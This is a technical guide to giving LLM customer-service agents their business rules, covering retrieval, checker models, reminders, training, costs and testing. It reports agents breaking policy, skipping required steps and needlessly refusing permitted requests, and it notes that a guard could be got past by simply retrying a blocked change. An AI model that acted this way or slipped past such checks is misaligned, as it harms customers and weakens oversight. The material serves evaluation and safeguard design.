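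None of these experiments separates the two effects. Doing so would require testing the same evaluative rules on the same cases under four conditions: full context and retrieval, each with and without a written verdict. Several people would also need to judge every case, since a single answer key would hide the disagreement that makes these rules difficult.

### Handling contested rules

The simplest remedy is to ask for the missing fact. In the joint-account case, one tactful question would tell the agent whether the husband has died. Asking helps much less with evaluative terms. The prompt in DRIP-R told agents to collect all the relevant facts before deciding, and they still reached different outcomes. A question can also reveal to a customer which answer will get a refund, so the agent should check the records first if they contain the fact.

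Exceptions and definitions should reach the model together with the rule they change. *MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems for language models, counts a conditional rule as retrieved only if both the behaviour and its condition reach the model. A company could test its selector in a similar way, counting a miss if it returns the signature rule without the exception for deaths. Returning whole sections wouldn't be enough in the bank's case, because the documents are separate and someone would have to link them in advance. Precedence rules fit better in the permanent part of the prompt, because there are usually few of them and a search is unlikely to find them.

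#### Letting doubtful rules through

If a selector leaves out a rule whose trigger is open to dispute, the acting model cannot assess whether the rule applies. It is therefore safer for the selector to include rules that might apply and mark them as doubtful. Permissions may benefit most from this, since they were harder to retrieve than prohibitions in the airline tests.

The cost is that the acting model has more triggers to judge. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Instruction Following*, measured this with models of that time. One task was to work out how two people in a story are related, using a rule that spells out the chain of relatives between them. The team gave models either the right rule alone or the right rule and two others:

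| Model | Right rule only | Two extra rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o | 81.2% | 65.5% |
| gpt-4-turbo | 82.7% | 63.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 95.5% | 63.8% |

The same three models lost only about one percentage point when naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases, perhaps because they had already learned much of the law in training.

Sun and colleagues also separated failures to pick the right rule from failures to apply it. Models tended to pick the wrong rule when its condition was long, as in the family stories. When the condition was simple but the conclusion went against common sense, they tended to pick the right rule and then misapply it. A chain of relatives is complicated but not vague, so these results are only a rough guide to evaluative triggers. Still, they suggest that even two extra rules can hurt performance when each trigger takes work to check.

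#### Settling the meaning in advance

Courts reduce disagreement about borderline cases partly by following earlier decisions, and He and colleagues list this among the legal safeguards that methods for training models on written principles lack. A company could attach decided cases to its rules. For "unused condition", they might say that headphones tested for two hours qualify and that a mattress someone has slept on for a week doesn't. These examples would show the model how the company interprets the rule. They would also give a search more text to match, as court decisions did in the German exam cases. None of the studies here measured whether such examples make agents agree more often about when a rule applies.

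Some evidence suggests that clarifying the rule itself helps. When Borkakoty and colleagues repeated 80 scenarios with added text that resolved the ambiguities, the average score for policy adherence rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. Putting fixed directives in the agent's prompt worked less well, because they sometimes forced an outcome that contradicted the model's own reasoning. The scores measure the quality of the decisions, so they don't show whether the models agreed with each other more often.

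A developer can also tell the model how to read rules in general. He et al. took the five rules that models disagreed about most and tried 12 instructions based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. The models disagreed most, or close to it, when they had no such instruction, though which instructions helped depended on the rule. More agreement doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. If every model reads "emergency" narrowly, they may all refuse to help a customer whose child is in hospital.

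#### Escalating when readings differ

Some cases will remain open, and the agent can pass those to a person. To find them, a developer can have several models, or several runs of one model, judge the same case and measure how far they disagree. He and colleagues use Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of judges who reach each verdict and the sum runs over the verdicts. With logarithms to base 2, a unanimous panel scores 0. Five judges who split four to one score 0.72, and a three-to-two split scores 0.97. The company then chooses a score above which a person decides. Kazemi Rad's team used a similar signal to train its model, labelling a policy as difficult according to how often three models agreed on the verdict.

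The DRIP-R results suggest that if the company required all four models to agree, about 96% of its scenarios would go to a person, although a far smaller share of ordinary returns would. Requiring two runs of GPT-4.1 to agree would send only about 30%. But GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than three times as often as it agreed with GPT-5, so repeated runs of one model would let through many cases that another model would decide differently.

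The person who takes over can have the authority to decide for the company, but won't necessarily interpret the rule better, since the annotators in DRIP-R disagreed about these cases too. If the company records the decision with the rule, the next agent that handles a similar return can follow that decision.

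## Choosing, combining and testing the designs

A company that passes contested cases to a person still has to decide how its agent gets the rules for the rest. Full context has worked better with some models and rule-sets, and retrieval with others, so measurements on the company's own cases are a better guide than published comparisons.

### Counting and sorting the rules

Choosing a design starts with counting the rules and their tokens. Three hundred rules of 60 tokens each come to 18,000 tokens, which fits in any current model's context and is less than a tenth of the length of the simulated bank's documents. The count may shrink because much of a policy document isn't rules, as Voboril found with Erste Bank's lending policy.

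The number of rules that apply at once matters as much as the total. A developer can estimate it by marking every rule that applied to each of about 50 past cases.

The next step is to sort the rules by how much harm missing one would do and by the kind of trigger each has. A simple test of harm is whether staff could fix the result the next day if the agent missed the rule. They can correct a wrong savings rate, but they may not be able to recover a payment to a stranger.

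| Kind of trigger | Staff can undo the error | Staff can't undo the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fact already in the conversation | Retrieve the rule | Keep the rule in context, with code that blocks the tool call |
| A fact the agent has to look up | Retrieve again after each tool result | Keep the rule in context, with code that checks the record before the call |
| An evaluative term | Keep the rule in context, with decided examples | Keep the rule in context, and send doubtful cases to a person |

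This table is a judgement based on separate findings, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Measuring before choosing

The developer then runs the agent on the same cases with no rules, with all the rules and with exactly the rules that apply to each case. If the agent does badly even with the applicable rules, neither design will help much, and the rules need rewriting or the model needs replacing. If it does about as well with all the rules as with the applicable ones, there is little reason to build a selector. If it does much better with the applicable ones, retrieval is worth trying.

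Small tests can mislead. With 100 cases and a success rate of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, so the true rate could easily be nine points higher or lower. Running two designs on the same cases and comparing them case by case is more sensitive, because cases that both pass or both fail don't show which is better. If the designs differ on 20 of the 100 cases and one passes 15 of those, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The same ten-point gap between two separate sets of 100 cases would leave much more doubt about which design is better.

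The developer tests the selector by stopping recorded conversations at their decision points and counting how often it returns every rule that applies. Rules need a separate figure if missing them could cause a mistake that can't be undone, because a good average can hide those misses. Finally, the developer tests the whole agent with the selector in place.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 40% of cases with no rules, 72% with all of them and 80% with the right ones. The break-even formula gives 0.80, so a selector that finds the complete set in 70% of cases would lower success from 72% to about 68%. If a cheaper model scored 50% with all the rules but matched the other two scores, the same selector would raise its success to about 68%. Changing the model can therefore reverse the choice, so the developer should repeat the measurements after each change.

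When the two designs get similar results, full context is the better default for a rule-set of this size because it has fewer parts to maintain and can't leave a rule out. A company can also combine the designs.

### Keeping the critical rules in context

If 30 of the 300 rules are critical, the developer can keep those in the prompt permanently, which takes 1,800 tokens, and retrieve the rest. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested something similar in the simulated bank. They wrote three plain-language files, about 4,600 tokens in all, on banking procedures, handling a conversation and searching the documents. These files, which they call declarative skills, were always in the system prompt, so the agent didn't have to open them. The procedures file gave the preconditions for each operation, such as having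 no dispute pending before a credit-limit increase.

Five models attempted the bank's 97 tasks once with the files and once without. When the agents also received exactly the documents they needed, the files seemed to hurt performance slightly: agents with the files did better on 36 tasks and worse on 49. When the agents had to search for the documents, those with the files did better on 37 tasks and worse on 22. The difference between these two results is statistically significant, though neither result is significant alone.

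Across both settings combined, the files made no difference to task success. An earlier version of the study had reported a general improvement, but it disappeared when the team compared the arms task by task and used the same simulated customer throughout. The most likely explanation for the remaining pattern is that permanent rules make up for what a search misses and only add unnecessary text when it misses nothing. Real searches do miss things, so the result modestly supports combining the two. The team didn't choose the files' contents by harm, so the study doesn't test whether that is a good way to select permanent rules.

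The files raised the share of data-changing tool calls that had the right details by 1 to 11 points in all ten combinations of model and setting. But a typical task needs eight such calls, and all of them have to be right, so few extra tasks succeeded.

One critical rule in the bank requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before changing anything. Claude Haiku 4.5, when given the right documents, broke this rule in 41.7% of tasks without the files and 15.6% with them, but its task success also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. Program code did better when Lim and colleagues made the software refuse any change before verification. None of DeepSeek-v4-Pro's 467 attempted changes got through early, and its task success stayed about the same. Permanent text is therefore most useful for critical rules that code can't check.

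### Checking proposed actions with a second model

A second model can check some of those rules. *PolicyGuard*, the airline checker, uses the full policy, a checklist for each tool and the conversation. It intercepts each tool call that would change data, then either allows it or tells the agent what is missing. The agent still has the whole policy in its prompt.

On 50 airline tasks, the checker raised pass^4 from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model checked its own agent's calls in a separate role. Nearly all of the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With the checker, all three agents got these right in all four trials. In the 26 tasks that required a permitted change, Sonnet gained two tasks, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini gained none.

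The details of the checker matter a lot:

- Without the per-tool checklist, the gain was only two points for each agent.
- Without the conversation, none of 104 runs that required a permitted change succeeded, since the checker couldn't tell whether the customer had agreed to anything.
- When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, pass^4 reached 50%, compared with 58% for a separate checker.
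- With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the checker, it reached 52%.

With only 50 tasks, a difference of two points is a single task, so the order of the weaker versions means little.

A checker's instructions also need to cover requests that take several steps. The reviewer's prompt in *Reinforced Agent* (2026) states that partial completion is not an error if it makes reasonable progress. Without such an instruction, a reviewer could reject a necessary first step because it doesn't yet give the customer what they asked for.

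### Reminding the agent at each turn

A check on tool calls comes too late for rules about what the agent does before the call, so some developers remind the agent of the relevant rules as it works. Repeating the whole rule-set helped a lot in Epstein's image chats but little in Zwerdling's airline tests. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* that showing the agent relevant excerpts before each step helped more than repeating the full policy, but that neither was sufficient.

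*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) makes the reminder much more specific. A model first turns the policy into a flowchart of the steps and branches for each kind of request. Before the agent answers the customer, a second model reads the policy, the flowchart and the conversation, and finds the first step the agent hasn't completed. It then sends the agent a short message about that step. Ordinary code stores each request's position in the flowchart, so the second model doesn't have to work it out from scratch every time.

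The team compared this with the checker, using GPT-5.4 for the agent, the checker and the reminders. The agent always had the full policy, and the scores are pass^4:

| Domain | Full policy only | With a check on each change | With a reminder at each turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, 50 tasks | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop, 114 tasks | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Phone company, 114 tasks | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

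The phone company's policy has long troubleshooting procedures, in which the agent diagnoses a fault, asks the customer to change a setting and checks whether this worked. In many of those steps the agent changes nothing itself, so the checker has nothing to intercept. In the shop, the reminders helped the agent complete only two more tasks. At the airline, the agent completed more of the permitted changes with the reminders than with the checker, but it no longer handled two of the 24 refusal tasks reliably.

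On 40 of the phone-company tasks, reminders based on the raw policy raised pass^4 from 25.0% to 35.0%, while reminders based on the flowchart raised it to 67.5%. Putting the flowchart in the agent's own prompt, without reminders, gave 32.5% on these tasks and lowered the score in the shop from 57.5% to 35.0%. The agent seems to benefit much more from being told its next step than from having another document to follow.

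The second model costs about $0.40 per conversation, and the agent can ignore its reminders. The software blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. Irreversible actions therefore still need a guard that blocks every unauthorised attempt.

### Training the policy into the model

Training can remove most of the rules from the prompt. OpenAI did this with general safety rules. It taught its o-series models the text of its safety specifications and trained them to reason about the relevant parts before answering (*Deliberative alignment*, 2024). *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that the whole policy is not put in context because the long prompts are slow and the model may still miss an instruction.

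OpenAI selected the rules while preparing the training data. Each training prompt was labelled with its safety category, and the model that wrote the example answers was given the policies relevant to that category. *STAR-1* (2025), an openly published version of the method, has eight such policies. For example, a request for help with an email to steal someone's banking details is labelled as privacy and paired with the privacy policy. After training, the model has no policy in its prompt and no selector, so it has to recognise the category and recall the rules itself.

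General safety rules change less often than a company's refund policy. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied training on business rules. The researchers generated artificial policies and replaced each one in the prompt with a short identifier. The models first trained on paraphrases, questions and simulated situations based on the policy, then on worked examples of complete tasks. Using identifiers shortened the input by up to 97.3%, which would cut an 18,000-token prompt to under 500 tokens.

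The effect on accuracy depended on the model and on how deeply the policy nested its conditions:

| Model | Levels of nested conditions | Policy in the prompt | Trained, 1,000 worked examples | Trained, 30,000 worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 44% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62% | 27% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 57% | 99% |
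| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4% | 43% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 36% | 85% |

Training greatly improved Qwen2.5, which could hardly use the policy when it was in the prompt. Qwen3 could already use the policy that way, and after training on 30,000 examples it did slightly worse than with the policy in the prompt. Few companies have 30,000 worked examples of their own policy being applied. On τ-bench's retail tasks, with only 282 examples, training raised Qwen3's success rate from 27.0% to 28.7%, which fits a gain of two tasks, from 31 to 33 out of 115. The input became 34.8% shorter, a much smaller reduction than the headline figure, because the policy made up only about a third of the original input.

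The main drawback of training a model on its rules is that the rules are hard to update. Liu and colleagues gave the trained Qwen3 new rules that conflicted with the policy it had learned. The model succeeded in at most 8% of tasks when a new policy replaced the old one entirely, and in at most 25% when only part of the policy changed. The untrained model, with its policy in the prompt, succeeded in 53%. A shop that shortened its return period from 30 days to 14 couldn't rely on a line in the prompt to correct a trained agent, and would need to prepare new examples and train it again.

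Training doesn't remove the need for selection either, because a company with several policies must still use a routing or retrieval system to supply the right identifier. The team also tried retrieval in place of training, using GraphRAG, which organises a document around the people and things it mentions. It answered none of the 50 test queries on each of two policies. For a query about booking a ticket, for instance, it could miss the baggage rule for the customer's membership level. This preliminary test is weak evidence about other kinds of search, several of which have done far better on rules.

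For now, training makes the most sense when the rule-set is stable and too long to send each time, and the company can train the model.

### What the rules cost in tokens

Suppose a conversation has 20 turns and the acting model runs once per turn. If the software sends an 18,000-token rule-set on every turn, the model reads 360,000 tokens of rules in total. If the software instead retrieves five rules per turn, totaling 300 tokens, and removes them after each turn, the model reads 6,000. If the retrieved rules stay in the transcript, the model reads 300 tokens of rules on the first turn, 600 on the second and 6,000 on the last, for a total of 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 63,000.

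Prompt caching narrows the cost gap between retrieving rules and placing the whole rule-set in context. The provider stores the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and charges less when the next request starts with the same text. How the model processes each token depends on the tokens before it, so the stored results are valid only up to the first difference between the two prompts. If the prompt begins with the current time, the provider has to process all 18,000 tokens of rules again whenever the time changes.

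In tests on long agent tasks, *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching the system prompt cut costs by 41–81%, depending on the model. The study recommends leaving changing values out of the system prompt, or at least putting them at its end. Changing the list of available tools can also prevent caching, so selectors that switch tools on and off can lose these savings.

Discounts vary between providers. To see how much the order of the text matters, assume that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and that the conversation grows by 500 tokens a turn. With the whole rule-set first, the rules cost 18,000 tokens at full price on the first turn and the equivalent of 19 × 1,800 = 34,200 afterwards. The conversation adds 10,000 new tokens, plus 95,000 that the model reads again at a tenth of the price. The total is equivalent to 71,700 full-price tokens. The same arithmetic for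 other arrangements gives:

| Arrangement | Without caching | With caching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 300 rules, before the conversation | 465,000 | 71,700 |
| Five new rules each turn, after the conversation | 111,000 | 25,500 |
| Five new rules each turn, before the conversation | 111,000 | 111,000 |
| A model selects from all 300 rules, and five go after the conversation | 576,000 | 97,200 |

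With caching, retrieved rules belong at the end of the prompt. If they are at the top and keep changing, the provider can never reuse the conversation that follows them, so five such rules cost more than the whole rule-set would.

If a selector reads every rule at each turn, the acting model has less to read, but the selector still reads 18,000 tokens. If the selector's price per token is a tenth of the acting model's, the last total falls from 97,200 to about 32,700. These figures leave out the selector's output. Writing ten tokens about each of 300 rules at every turn would add 60,000 tokens over the conversation, and providers usually charge more for output than for input.

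Real costs also depend on how long the cache lasts and how often the agent searches. In the bank tests by Lim and colleagues, a task with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $0.09 on average when the agent had the right documents in its prompt and $0.46 when it had to search for them. This shows that repeated searching can cost far more than one lookup per turn, but it doesn't compare searching with full context, because the cheaper prompt contained only the documents the task needed.

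For a rule-set of this size, token cost will seldom decide which design to use. At $3 per million tokens, the difference between 71,700 and 25,500 tokens is about 14 cents a conversation. Preventing one extra $10 error in every 70 conversations would save about the same amount.

### A test plan

Each important rule needs at least three kinds of test case: one where it applies, one where it nearly applies, and one where another rule overrides it. To test the 48-hour wait on replacement cards, a customer could ask for a new card 47 hours after closing the old one, and again at 49 hours. For the rule that both holders of a joint account must sign, a customer whose husband has died could test the override. The cases where a rule nearly applies show whether the agent understands the rule's condition or only reacts to its topic.

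Malik, Singh and Azad of Fujitsu use a similar method in a contract-review system that is also called *PolicyGuard* but is unrelated to the airline checker. For each rule, they take an acceptable passage, rewrite it so that it breaks the rule, and check whether the system detects the violation. If it doesn't, a model repairs the rule or the question used to check it.

The number of rules tested is more informative than the number of conversations run. *PROBE* (2026) splits τ-bench's policy into ten rules and measures coverage by rule, so each rule tested adds ten percentage points. The hardest rules to test apply only when the agent commits to changing the database, so even a thousand conversations would leave them untested if all ended in an early refusal.

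#### What to count

Tests need to count violations and needless refusals separately. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) notes that an agent on τ-bench gets zero for breaking a rule even if it fulfils the customer's request. It also gets zero for refusing a legitimate request, so the score doesn't distinguish the two. When the *PolicyGuard* team tried Zwerdling's code guards with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent's score on the 24 refusal tasks rose to 100%, but it reliably completed only 5 of the 26 permitted changes, down from 13.

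Overall accuracy can be just as misleading when violations are rare. In Fujitsu's tests, labelling every clause compliant would have been 86.5% accurate but found no violations. GPT-4.1, given the policy and the contract, was 75.8% accurate.

A third count should cover cases where the agent gets the right result but skips a required step. On airline tasks where a change was permitted, GPT-5.4 skipped a required lookup before 33.8% of the changes it made. On the phone-company tasks, Kang and colleagues found that only 35.4% of its successful runs followed the whole procedure.

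#### How often to repeat a test

A single run is weak evidence that an agent will follow a rule every time. Even if an agent follows the rule in eight independent trials, its true violation rate could still be as high as 31%, since an agent with that rate would pass all eight about 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a violation. For irreversible actions, writing a guard is usually easier than running that many trials.

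Repeated trials are needed even when the model's temperature is set to zero, which is supposed to make its output nearly repeatable. At that setting, with the raw policy in its prompt, GPT-4.1 judged 76.1% of Fujitsu's contract questions correctly in one run, but only 69.1% correctly in every one of ten runs. When it only extracted facts and code applied the rules, the figures were 93.4% and 92.1%.

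Agents being compared have to face the same simulated customer. Qwen3.5-Flash changed data before verifying the customer's identity in 32.0% of bank tasks when GPT-4o mini played the customer, and in 10.4% when DeepSeek-v4-Pro did. If two agents faced different simulated customers, a difference in their results could therefore come from the customers rather than the agents.

#### What to log and when to retest

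For every decision point, the log should record which rules the selector supplied, their versions, and whether they were still in the context window when the agent acted. It should also record the prompt as the model received it. In Lim and colleagues' first tests, three small models scored 1% or less, but the results had to be discarded because the software running the models had cut about two-thirds of each prompt, including the bank's policy, without reporting an error.

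When a test fails, the developer can check the log for the governing rule. If the rule is missing, the selector or the context management failed. If it was there, the developer can rerun the case several times with only the rules it needs. If the model then passes consistently, that suggests the other rules were getting in the way. If it keeps failing, that suggests the model can't apply the rule or the rule is badly written.

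Every rule change requires new tests, but what to test depends on the design. With retrieval, a new rule can push an old one out of the top five results, even if the two are unrelated in practice. The developer can rerun the selector alone on all the stored decision points, which takes little compute, and then run full conversations only where the selected rules have changed. With full context, a new rule could affect any answer, so the developer needs to run full conversations for the critical cases and a sample of the rest. A change to the model or the harness requires running the whole test suite.
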